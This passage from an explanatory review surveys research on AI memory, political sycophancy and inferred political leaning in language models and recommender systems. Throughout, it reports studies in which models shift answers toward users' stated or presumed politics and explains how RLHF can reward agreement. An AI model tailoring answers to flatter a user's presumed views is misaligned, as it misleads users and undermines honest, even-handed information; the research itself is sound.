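Dash and colleagues also built a tool, the Attribution Shield, that would warn users before they send a message. It predicts what note ChatGPT might write and suggests a more impersonal wording. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting. The researchers built versions with three openly available models, which they either trained on data from five users or gave ten examples. A prediction took less than half a second.

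The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages that had originally produced notes. GPT-4o judged that 94% of the rewordings from the trained version, and all of those from the version with examples, revealed less about the user than the originals. Human raters largely agreed, and found that the answers remained useful in 87% of cases with the trained version and 91% with the version with examples.

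This test compared wordings but did not establish whether ChatGPT would still have saved a note after the rewording. The Nirvana case gives some reason to think it might, because ChatGPT saved a note from a request for similar bands, which was already impersonal. Rewording also has to keep the topic for the answer to be useful. If the man with the horse trailer asked how "one" words a flyer for a church supper, the question would still mention the church. The Shield is better suited to hiding that a user has an illness than to hiding a pattern of interests that builds up over months.

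If ChatGPT made a note of every message, the share of notes with personal data would rise from 28% to between 32% and 35%, depending on the version, according to a rough estimate from the same prediction tool. This increase is modest, but there would be many more notes. A feature that draws on whole chat histories has access to all of that material.

### A saved view on abortion and the answers that followed

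Dash and colleagues examined what ChatGPT saved but not how it used that information. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, followed invented users from their first political remarks to ChatGPT's later answers. They opened three new accounts and used GPT-4o throughout. One account represented a user with views typical of Republican voters, and another represented a user with views typical of Democrats. The third had memory switched off for comparison.

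Each partisan user had four opinions. The Republican user put gun rights before gun control, wanted abortion to be illegal, opposed diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes and worried about vaccination. The Democratic user held the opposite views. Neither named a party. The researchers first typed statements of these opinions without rewording them and repeated them up to ten times, but ChatGPT saved nothing.

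They then tried discussing the issues, giving reasons and answering ChatGPT's questions. After eight messages from the Democratic user about abortion, ChatGPT saved a note without being asked. The note began "Strongly supports abortion rights" and summarised the user's arguments, including a remark about men in positions of power. Immediately afterwards, ChatGPT saved the bare statements on DEI and gun control, each at the first attempt.

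The Republican user had more trouble getting views saved. ChatGPT saved nothing after 11 messages in favour of gun rights. In a discussion of abortion, it saved a note at the fifth message and then added a short statement on gun rights. It responded to 20 messages against DEI programmes and 10 about vaccination only with counterarguments, and saved those two views when the researchers explicitly told it to. ChatGPT may record conservative views less readily, but the researchers used one account per side and held different conversations on each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The test does show that ChatGPT could save an opinion on abortion without being asked.

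With the notes in place, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu opened new chats and asked eight questions about recent news, scientific developments, the world's biggest problems, ways to improve America, ways to improve the world, climate change, immigration and voter registration. Using the third account, they also put each set of opinions into ChatGPT's custom instructions, a settings box where users describe themselves, and asked the questions again.

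Some answers clearly differed in emphasis. Asked for the three biggest problems in the world, ChatGPT put conflict first and environmental problems last for the Republican user with saved notes. For the Democratic user and the account without information, it put climate change first and conflict last. Asked how to improve America, it suggested teaching national history and supporting local businesses to the Republican user, and affordable college and stronger DEI initiatives to the Democratic user. The DEI suggestion probably came straight from a saved note, and the Democratic user had also talked about education while discussing abortion and vaccination. The ranking of world problems went beyond the four opinions the users had stated, none of which concerned climate change or war.

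Custom instructions sometimes had a more obvious effect. When they contained the four Republican opinions, ChatGPT proposed finishing physical border barriers, although none of these opinions concerned immigration. But its descriptions of climate change were much alike, and its choice of news stories had no clear relation to the user's politics.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured how many words the answers shared. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of different words that appear in both answers by the number that appear in either:

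J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Two answers of 100 different words each, with 39 in common, would score 39 ÷ 161, or about 0.24. These are some of the averages across the questions:

| Answers compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Democratic notes and no information | 0.31 |
| Republican notes and no information | 0.25 |
| Republican notes and Democratic notes | 0.24 |
| Republican notes and Republican custom instructions | 0.23 |

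The researchers note that the answers without information were closest to the Democratic ones, which fits earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left by default. But in the bottom row, two sets of answers for the same Republican opinions had slightly less in common than the answers for opposing users. At this scale, word overlap cannot separate the effect of politics from ordinary variation between answers.

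That variation is hard to judge because the researchers got only one answer to each question per condition, except for the two questions about news and science, which they asked twice. They also acknowledge that some layout differences may have arisen because OpenAI rolled out a new answer style to the accounts at different times.

In this small qualitative study, ChatGPT saved a political view that nobody had told it to save, and its later answers on other subjects matched the user's side in ways that are hard to attribute entirely to chance. This is fairly good evidence that such effects are possible, but estimating how often they happen, or how far the answers shift, takes larger experiments that repeat each question many times. Both partisan users had also stated political opinions outright, so the study provides little evidence about users like the man with the horse trailer, whose memory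 mentions only a truck, a church supper and a school.

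## Answers that change with the user's presumed politics

After Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's invented users told ChatGPT their opinions, its answers matched their side. Larger experiments measure political sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its political answers towards the views it attributes to the user. The user may state an identity ("I'm a conservative Republican") or an opinion ("abortion should be illegal"), or may give only indirect cues, such as mentioning a truck and a church supper. Researchers call it implicit personalization when a model's answers change because of what it infers about a user, without the user asking for this. Most experiments use stated identities and opinions, which are much easier to vary than indirect cues.

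### One sentence before the question

Researchers who give political questionnaires to language models usually find that the models lean left. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested how much that result depends on who seems to be asking. They used six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

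The questions came from three questionnaires. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. The Political Typology quiz, from the American polling organisation Pew, supplied 25 questions. The other 1,556 came from Pew's American Trends Panel, a survey with data on how Democrats and Republicans answered nearly all of them. Each model first answered every question with no introduction from the asker. It then answered 587 of them under six conditions that differed only in what the asker said about himself. This produced 30,990 responses across all models.

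The main results concern the 500 panel questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. For each question, the researchers calculated whether the model's answer was closer to the Democrats' or the Republicans'. They used the normalised Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the ordered options to match another, as a share of the greatest possible distance. Suppose a question has four options and the model picks the first. If 60% of Democrats chose the first option, 30% the second and 10% the third, their answers are on average half a step from the model's. The greatest possible distance is three steps, so the normalised distance is 0.17. If the Republicans' answers are on average two steps away, their distance is 0.67, and the model's answer counts as closer to the Democrats'.

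| What the asker said | Answers closer to Democrats, range across six models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

On the Political Compass Test, the conservative introduction also moved five of the six models from left of centre to right of centre. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher studying AI, the share of answers closer to Democrats changed by no more than five points for any model, so the large shift was not a reaction to introductions in general.

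A model could take the full sentence, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", as a request to answer the way a conservative Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the effect. In two of their milder conditions, the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or at the Center for American Progress, a progressive one. Neither claim reads as a request to play a role, and the answers still moved in the same lopsided way, though less far.

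### Why the shift to the right was larger

On average, the conservative introduction moved the answers 0.081 towards Republicans on the distance scale, while the progressive one moved them only 0.010 towards Democrats. The headline finding that the shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left comes from these figures. The exact factor means little because the leftward shift is so close to zero. When the researchers ran the main conditions three more times, the progressive introduction produced no average change in distance from Democrats.

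Törnberg and Schimmel favour a ceiling explanation. A model that already gives the Democratic answer to three questions in four has little room to move further left and plenty of room to move right. The percentages in the table fit this, since the two effects differ much less when measured against the room available. The progressive introduction raised the share of Democratic answers by 10 to 17 points out of a possible 23 to 30, or roughly half the room. The conservative introduction lowered it by 28 to 62 points out of a possible 70 to 77, or about 40% to 80% of the room.

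Among the six models, those that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and moved least for the progressive one (−0.79). The researchers argue that if the default lean were a firm conviction, the models with the strongest lean should have moved least for the conservative asker. These correlations are suggestive, but with six models a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. The pattern would also appear if every model imitated a typical conservative when prompted, because models that started further left would have further to move.

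A follow-up experiment tested what the models infer about an asker who gives no introduction. On the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers asked each model to name the option the asker wanted to hear and then to give its own answer. With no introduction, the models picked the option Democrats favour 75% of the time and the one Republicans favour 11% of the time. They picked the Democratic option 87% of the time for the progressive asker and 19% of the time for the conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unknown asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or someone similar, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

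Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the default lean is partly an accommodation to an imagined academic. That may be right, but a model could also name the Democratic option because it treats that option as correct and assumes that people want correct answers. The models also didn't describe a very partisan asker. They placed him at 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint. When the asker claimed to be an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing homework, the answers barely changed. So the left lean seems to be real for a wide range of ordinary askers, but it gives way when someone says he is a conservative.

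### A group profile against an opinion

Törnberg and Schimmel varied only identities. Fu, Meng and colleagues (August 2026) separated identities from opinions in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* and let the models write freely. They tested 13 models on 450 short news items, each with evidence for both sides of an American policy dispute. In one item, stricter air quality standards raise investment in renewable energy by 22% and factories' compliance costs by 12%.

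Each of the 13 models commented on the news in up to 200 words under four conditions. In the first, it received only the news. In the second, the hidden instructions that precede a chat also contained a profile of the user, based on one of nine political groups that Pew has identified among Americans. In the third, the user gave a passionate opinion on the news but revealed nothing else about themselves. The fourth combined a profile with an opinion. Three language models, two of them among the 13, then scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

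All 13 models moved towards the politics of the profile. To compare them, Fu and colleagues took the gap between a model's pull to the right and its pull to the left:

| Model | Gap from profiles | Gap from opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi, a Chinese model, followed the profile closely but leaned against opinions that users stated. Across all 13 models, those that responded more to profiles tended to respond less to stated opinions (rank correlation −0.76). A test that used only stated opinions would have made Kimi appear almost free of sycophancy.

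Profiles and opinions together shifted the models' answers by 3.8 to 7.1 points on average, well below the 6.6 to 10.5 points their separate effects add up to. When the two conflicted, the models sometimes followed the profile. Kimi's answers moved 6.9 points to the right for a user whose profile said "Committed Conservatives" but who had just argued for the left-wing side. The model treated the user as a typical member of his group despite his stated opinion.

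The slant was also harder to spot when it came from a profile. The judges flagged 18% of the comments on the news alone for treating one position as the only defensible one, compared with 38% when the user gave an opinion and 30% with a profile.

Fu and colleagues describe the effect of profiles as stereotyping, because the model has to infer what such a person would think about, say, air quality. But the model doesn't have to infer the user's politics, because the profiles state them. The one for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" mentions strong support for Donald Trump and lists 97% of the group as identifying with or leaning towards the Republicans. The instructions also told the model that it was writing for this user and should offer an opinion, which comes close to asking for a tailored answer. A memory feature works in a similar way, though, when it adds notes about the user to the model's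 input. The scores are approximate, since the judges' ratings had a correlation of only 0.63 with those of human raters on 100 comments from the combined condition.

### Who gets an answer at all

A model has little chance to stay out of politics when it must pick an option or offer an opinion, but Timoneda's 7,500 scripted conversations, published in September 2026, allowed models to decline. In each conversation, an invented user stated his views while chatting for seven turns. He then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a straight answer. Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if the tested model gave no view of its own, even if it set out both sides at length. Two language models scored the remaining answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

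| System | Replies that refused | Average answers across the five types of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none |

GPT-5.5 almost always answered, and its answers moved towards the user's presumed politics. Claude rarely took a position, but it answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and everyone else about 3% of the time. If Timoneda had scored refusals as a neutral 5, as some earlier studies did, Claude would have looked even-handed.

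Some systems leaned towards the user's side before refusing to answer direct questions at the end. DeepSeek and Mistral declined most of these questions, but their replies had already drifted towards the user's side while he was still explaining his views. Even Gemma, which refused all 900 direct questions on abortion, leaned towards strongly liberal users in three of its four earlier replies.

How much the answers changed also depended on the topic. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, four gave nearly identical answers to sceptics and believers. Gemma often refused to answer sceptics, and Grok's answers shifted towards their view. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, Grok's answers scored 9.6 when it had no information about the user and 6.8 when the user was most sceptical.

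### Questionnaires and open-ended answers

In these experiments, a stated identity or opinion can move a model's answers, usually towards the user. The results differ on how far the answers move and whether they move further in one direction. The eightfold asymmetry doesn't reappear in free text. On abortion, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.8 with no information about the user, and moved from there by about 1.6 points for strong liberals and 2.0 for strong conservatives. In Fu and colleagues' study, the most responsive models moved up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left.

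Two models appear in both of these studies, and each behaved differently depending on the task. Gemma 4 shifted with the user's profile when Fu and colleagues asked for a comment on the news, but Timoneda could not get it to state a position on abortion. Mistral Small 3.2 was among the models most responsive to opinions in the news task, yet on abortion it refused more than three-quarters of the time and leaned liberal for all users when it did answer. For anyone auditing an assistant, a model's sycophancy score on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

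Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compare the formats most directly in *Framing the Narrative*. They asked ten models about ten disputed topics, using both multiple-choice and open questions. They varied the vocabulary ("undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants") and the assumptions in the question, such as whether immigration strains public services or helps the economy grow. For the seven models with openly available weights, scores in the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in about 71% of cases.

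Every model moved towards the side that the wording suggested, in both multiple-choice and open answers. Loaded vocabulary usually had more effect in multiple choice, and loaded assumptions in open answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found the opposite asymmetry to the one Törnberg and Schimmel found. A ceiling on the left cannot explain it, because wording that favoured the broadly liberal side moved answers by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, against 0.23 for wording that favoured the other side.

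Questionnaires thus seem to show the direction of the effect correctly for most models, but they can't show how large it will be in a chat or which users the assistant will decline to answer.

### When the user mentions no politics

The case of the man with the horse trailer is not much like one in which a user states a party or an opinion. There is far less evidence on indirect cues like his, and the findings are mixed.

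Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave eight of their models short biographies of the user that varied in race, gender, age, education and political ideology. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points on the five-point scale. In the six open-weight models, ideology explained 12% to 37% of the variation in answers that the other factors left unexplained, while no other trait explained more than 2%. Age, race and education made little difference to the answers, although all three are associated with voting in the United States.

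An older paper, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), found more of an effect. Its invented users declared which American football team they supported and then made requests that ChatGPT might refuse. ChatGPT refused fans of the Dallas Cowboys, who are among the most conservative in the league, much as it refused declared conservatives. Across all the teams, fans' politics correlated only moderately with refusals. The experiment also measured only refusals by a 2024 version of ChatGPT, so it shows little about the content of political answers today.

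Timoneda tested whether a user's view on one issue affects answers on another. At the end of the abortion conversations, the user asked about access to guns, which he had not mentioned. Only Grok's answers about guns changed with his views on abortion. The other five systems could infer his general ideology when asked, but they did not visibly use it here. This is the clearest experimental sign that current systems can infer someone's politics without acting on that inference.

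In the study closest to everyday use, by Jain and colleagues, 38 students chatted with an assistant for two weeks about whatever they liked. For each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, the researchers then asked either GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude Sonnet 4 to explain a policy the US government could adopt. The model answered once with the student's chat history and once without it. Without knowing which answer was which, the student rated how similar each was to their own views, from 1 to 4.

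Adding the chat history made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model had guessed the student's politics well. Students who called the model's guess "very accurate" rated the explanations written with their history as closer to their views than did students whose views the model had declined to guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT. This is what one would expect if the models infer a person's politics and then shift their explanations towards those views.

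Other explanations are possible. The researchers did not control what the students discussed, and the students whose politics were easiest to guess may have stated their opinions while talking about politics. Some students may also have rated generously, calling both the guess and the explanations accurate, and the published regression has no separate term for that. With 38 people and two models from 2025, the result is a good reason for further research, but it does not show how often assistants personalize political answers from inference alone.

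### How human ratings can reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is a late stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Once a model can produce fluent text, its developers have it write several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

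Raters are supposed to reward good answers, but they also tend to like answers that agree with the user. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier study in which raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. The reward model is trained on the raters' choices without their reasons, so if the answers they choose often agree with the user, it learns to reward agreement.

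Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose two answers are equally good and raters choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. In a standard reward model, this corresponds to a difference in reward of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. Developers limit how far training may pull the model from its starting point, and a number usually written β sets the strength of that limit. In theory, training then changes the odds of the agreeing answer as follows:

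new odds = old odds × e^(reward difference ÷ β)

With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A model that used to agree half the time would now agree 88% of the time, although the raters were nearly indifferent.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that collecting more ratings cannot solve this, because the question "which answer is better?" mixes quality with agreeableness from the start. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) is more hopeful. It proposes changing the training so that agreement with the user's stance cannot rise above its earlier level, while the model otherwise stays as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced.

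The explanation works best for views the user has stated, since raters can see those and notice whether an answer fits them. The same process could reward a model for picking up subtler cues, because the reward model scores an answer together with the conversation before it, but these experiments don't test that. Locating the cause would also require comparing a model before and after RLHF, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out, and the experiments don't do this. Some of the effect may come from the original training text, where a conservative's remark is often followed by another conservative's reply.

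Later decisions by developers matter too. Timoneda included a harmless question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and all six systems moved towards the user's taste, including those that refused to discuss abortion. Those systems could therefore adapt their answers to the user, but something in their training or instructions limited this on politics. The behaviour can also change between versions. In February 2026, Grok 3 usually refused to take a side on abortion, but when it did, it favoured legal abortion for liberal users and restrictions for conservative ones. By July, Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but no longer accommodated liberals.

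## Political leaning encoded inside models that were never asked for it

Timoneda found that five of six assistants could place a user on an ideological scale, but their answers about guns did not visibly change with the user's views on abortion. Answers alone therefore can't show whether a model has picked up someone's politics, so researchers examine the numbers the model computes while it processes text.

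Llama 3.1 8B, the small Meta model from the forum study, has 32 layers, and each produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every word or word fragment. No developer reserved any of these numbers for party preference. But if some tend to be slightly higher, and others slightly lower, when a Republican wrote the text, a suitable weighted sum of them will usually be higher for Republicans than for Democrats. Anyone who knows the weights can then infer the writer's party from the sum. The weights define a direction in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and how far a text lies along that direction indicates its writer's politics.

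Such directions seem to come from regularities in the training text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked this for gender in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, using OLMo 2, whose training data is public. When that data showed women in an occupation more often, the model tended to internally represent a user who mentioned having that job as more "female" (a correlation of 0.80).

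### Reading a direction and removing it

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a trait from an internal representation:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the model's list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a probability p between 0 and 1. To train a probe for party, researchers leave the language model unchanged. They run it on texts by people whose party they know, record h each time, and adjust w and b until p is high for Republicans and low for Democrats.

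Researchers can also use w to remove the direction from the representation:

h′ = h − (w·h)w/‖w‖²

The term ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The formula subtracts the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest unchanged.

Imagine a model with only two numbers per message, and a probe for "Republican" with w = (1, 2) and b = 0. The question about the horse trailer produces h = (2, 0), so w·h = 1×2 + 2×0 = 2, and p = σ(2), or about 0.88. Another user's question about a folding bicycle produces h = (1, −1), so w·h = −1 and p is about 0.27. Since ‖w‖² = 1² + 2² = 5, removal gives:

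Trailer: (2, 0) − 2/5 × (1, 2) = (1.6, −0.8)

Bicycle: (1, −1) + 1/5 × (1, 2) = (1.2, −0.6)

For both new lists, w·h′ is 0, so the probe now gives both users a probability of 0.5. But the lists still differ, and if Republicans' first number still tends to be higher after the removal, a new probe could partly recover users' party. Models often spread a trait over several directions, so removing one may not be enough.

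### Stereotyped hobbies in chat models

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used probes on chat models to test four user traits: age, gender, race and socio-economic status. They did not test political leaning, so the study is relevant to political inference only by analogy.

Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 artificial conversations with three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each, the user introduced themselves, with or without naming a trait, and then asked for advice in six further messages. These messages mentioned either neutral things, such as bread, or things that research links to a particular group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. The researchers trained their probes on the introductions alone, so the training data contained none of the stereotyped items. The probes could also output "no information".

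When the user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of cases. But after stereotypically Asian items, the probe for Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama the figures were 24.6% and zero. The cues sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When the hobbies clashed with the stated gender, the probe for Llama assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. These tests used six stereotyped messages in a row, and real chats would usually contain fewer such cues.

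The researchers then tried to correct the models by steering, which means adding a multiple of a probe's weights to h while the model writes. Steering towards the identity a user had stated worked well. The models then rated that group as the most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. For users who had stated nothing, steering towards "no information" largely failed. In answers to indirect questions, such as a request for a story about the user, the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before.

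That failure matters for politics because most people who ask about trailers or recipes never say which party they support. To avoid guessing, an assistant would need the "no information" state that steering did not produce.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study of language models covered gender, race and class, but again not politics. The researchers used the representations of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, to rank vehicles by how rich a user who mentioned them appeared. For 89% of the pairs, the order matched that in a survey of Americans. The study also found that GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", but its career suggestions still varied with the sports listed in the user's memory.

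### A partisan direction in Llama

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) is the closest work on politics. Tam ran Llama 3.1 8B on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained a probe at every layer to predict the author's party. In the first few layers, the probes did little better than chance. By layer 18, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time.

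When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it answered correctly for 64.4% of the tweets. She concludes that the model encodes much more about party than its answers show. This percentage and the probe's measure different things, but her conclusion probably holds, because a probe this good would label roughly 85% of tweets correctly if the scores for each party follow a bell curve. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the probe was trained on labelled tweets, while the model answered without that training.

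Tam also changed the direction while the model completed 150 prompts. Pushing it left or right often reversed the model's stance on policies such as Medicare for All, and sometimes led the model to invent quotations from real politicians. It also changed answers to some everyday questions. The model suggested Austin and Portland as the best places to move to after a push to the left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha after a push to the right. Its advice on which car to buy did not become partisan. Removing the direction made a sentence about Bernie Sanders neutral, but the one about Medicare for All still came out conservative. Tam therefore says that removal weakens partisan content but does not guarantee neutrality.

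*The Neutral Mask* (2026) uses the same direction to test whether the later training that makes a model helpful and even-handed also removes its partisan structure. It compares Llama before and after that training on 84 prompts and concludes that the structure remains intact underneath.

Tam writes that models tailor their output to the politics they infer in a user, but her experiment does not test this. The direction she used separates politicians' tweets by political leaning, and she manually adjusted the model's activations along it. The direction may detect partisan text, whoever wrote it, in which case a Democrat who pasted in a Republican senator's speech for a summary would be classified as a Republican. In their work on gender, race and class, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti guarded against this problem by mentioning other people in the training prompts, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich".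 A probe for users' politics would likewise have to distinguish a conservative user from one who mentions a conservative brother. Nobody seems to have published such a probe trained on the chats of ordinary people whose politics are known.

### The left–right direction in X's contact recommender

The best evidence that models encode ordinary people's politics without being designed to comes from recommender systems, which choose what to show each user and need not involve a language model. *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) examines the "Who to follow" suggestions on X. X's system represents each account as a list of numbers, learned from behaviour such as following and reposting, and suggests accounts whose lists match the user's well.

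X does not publish these lists, so the researchers reconstructed them. Between January 2023 and May 2024, 682 volunteers in France used a browser extension that recorded more than 2.5 million suggestions. The researchers used these and data on who follows whom to estimate the 256 numbers per account that best explained the suggestions. On data they had held back, the reconstruction ranked a suggested account above one that X had not suggested 70% of the time. Simple rules, such as suggesting the most-followed friends of friends, did worse than chance.

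An existing dataset placed 8,249 of the accounts on a left–right scale, based on which members of parliament they followed and calibrated with surveys. The researchers found a direction in the 256 dimensions that had a correlation of 0.887 with this scale. Fitting 256 weights to random positions would produce a correlation of about 0.18. The best direction for age had a much weaker correlation, 0.562, and the political direction was largely separate from those for age and gender.

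The exact figure deserves some caution because both the reconstruction and the left–right scale rely on who follows whom, which may explain part of the match. Still, X's own system also uses following data, so it could learn politics the same way. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) support the general point in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*. They trained an elementary recommender on what nearly 40,000 X users had shared, and it also learned left–right positions, although its task did not involve them.

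Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then removed the political direction from their reconstruction. Other directions still carried some of the information, so they repeated the search and removal until no statistically significant link with the left–right scale remained. They generated 50 account suggestions per user before and after the removals. The suggested accounts became more politically varied, by about half a standard deviation, while the topics they posted about stayed nearly the same (a similarity of 0.948 out of 1).

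Removing political information therefore reduced relevance only slightly, at least as measured by topic. The researchers did not test whether people would have followed the new suggestions, and users may well find an account irrelevant if it covers a subject that interests them but takes the opposing political side. Removal may not increase variety either. In slides on a similar experiment that recommended media, Faverjon reports that reducing political information lowered political bias but also diversity.

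To find the direction, the researchers needed the political positions of thousands of users, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge a platform could hardly collect without breaking the GDPR. They suggest using public politicians and parties as reference points during training, and constraining the system so that it cannot predict their leaning. It is unclear whether this would also hide the politics of ordinary users, because their feeds reveal their views differently from politicians' feeds.

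### Community Notes needs an estimate of each rater's viewpoint

X does not appear to have designed its contact recommender to learn users' political leaning, but Community Notes, its crowdsourced fact-checking system, depends on something close to it. Contributors write notes on posts that may mislead, and others rate them. X wants to display notes that people on different sides find helpful, so its algorithm has to estimate which side each contributor is on.

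It does this with a formula that predicts the rating a person will give a note, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

predicted rating = β₀ + βₙ + βᵣ + θₙ·θᵣ

β₀ is a general baseline, βᵣ reflects how generous the rater is, and βₙ how helpful the note seems to people regardless of viewpoint. θᵣ is the rater's estimated viewpoint and θₙ the note's. When the two have the same sign, the predicted rating rises.

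In an example with invented figures, two equally generous raters have viewpoints of 0.8 and −0.8. For one note, the three β terms add up to 0.4 and θₙ is 0.5, so the predicted ratings are 0.8 and 0. For another, the β terms add up to 0.7 and θₙ is 0.05, so the predicted ratings are 0.74 and 0.66. X would favour the second note because its support depends little on viewpoint. Without the θ term, the algorithm could not distinguish broad approval from the enthusiasm of one large camp. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) also describe the system as separating ideology from quality.

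X's algorithm estimates every θ from the ratings alone, and X never specifies what θ stands for. For *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) ran X's published code on 133 million ratings to see what θ measures. In the United States, θₙ was negative for 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress and positive for 95% of those on posts by Democratic members. Across 13 countries, the estimates followed each country's main political divide fairly closely, and in Japan and Brazil that divide also involved attitudes to elites.

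These comparisons mostly concern notes and the people whose posts the notes criticise. X provides no information on raters' politics, so the researchers could not compare θᵣ with how raters would describe themselves. The model also has only one dimension. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out, the output of such a system can't show that it has combined several disagreements into one. θᵣ is therefore a rough estimate of a rater's political position, and it will be wrong for some people.

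X could not remove this direction without breaking the system. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, X can lawfully either obtain the raters' informed consent or abandon the method. Consent seems quite feasible, because X could ask people when they sign up as contributors.

### Grok's labels for posts

X has since added an explicit political label to the code that selects posts for users' timelines. In an audit of X's published code, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that Grok, a language model, can attach 13 annotations to each post under consideration. One gives the post's political inclination in plain words, with values that include left, right and neutral, so no probe is needed to read it.

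A comment in the code says the label is "used only for metrics tracking" and does not affect recommendations, and no filter or ranking step in the published code uses it. But the code can also log how many left, right and neutral posts it served to a viewer, together with that viewer's user ID, which would create a record of the political leaning of the posts that person was shown.

Both the annotations and this logging are off by default in the published code, and X can change such settings without publishing them. Bekavac and Mayer could not establish whether the logs exist in practice or whether they feed advertising or the training of other models. They would need X's live settings and a list of the services that read the logs. The audit shows that X built the means to record political exposure, but not that X profiles its users this way. (X's advertising categories are a separate system.)

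### The dilemma of unintended profiling

The contact recommender illustrates a dilemma that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti pose about Article 9. If the law permits unintended encoding of political leaning, companies can exploit it. If the law forbids such encoding, many systems are unlawful, including ones whose operators have never looked for a political direction.

They argue that banning only the political direction would also fail, because a company could instead use a permitted trait that correlates with politics. Banning every such trait would risk outlawing common machine-learning methods, since so many tastes correlate with politics. Now that outside researchers can find these directions, a company's claim that it did not know about them is less convincing.

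The best reply to the claim that encoding a political leaning amounts to profiling is that the model may not use the information. A successful probe shows that someone with labelled examples could extract a trait from the model's internal activations, not that the model relies on it. The trait can often be read just as easily from the text itself. In the study by Lee and colleagues, a simple classifier based on word counts did about as well as GPT-4o on single texts from Debate.org. If readability alone amounted to political profiling, a company would profile its users by storing their messages.

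Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) build this distinction into their method in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They trained a second language model to answer questions about what Llama's internal numbers encode about a user, and required it to pass two tests. Its answers had to match the assumptions visible in Llama's later replies, and changing the encoded trait had to change those replies. A version that read from one middle layer did well on the first test but could not reliably change Llama's behaviour, which required working with all layers at once.

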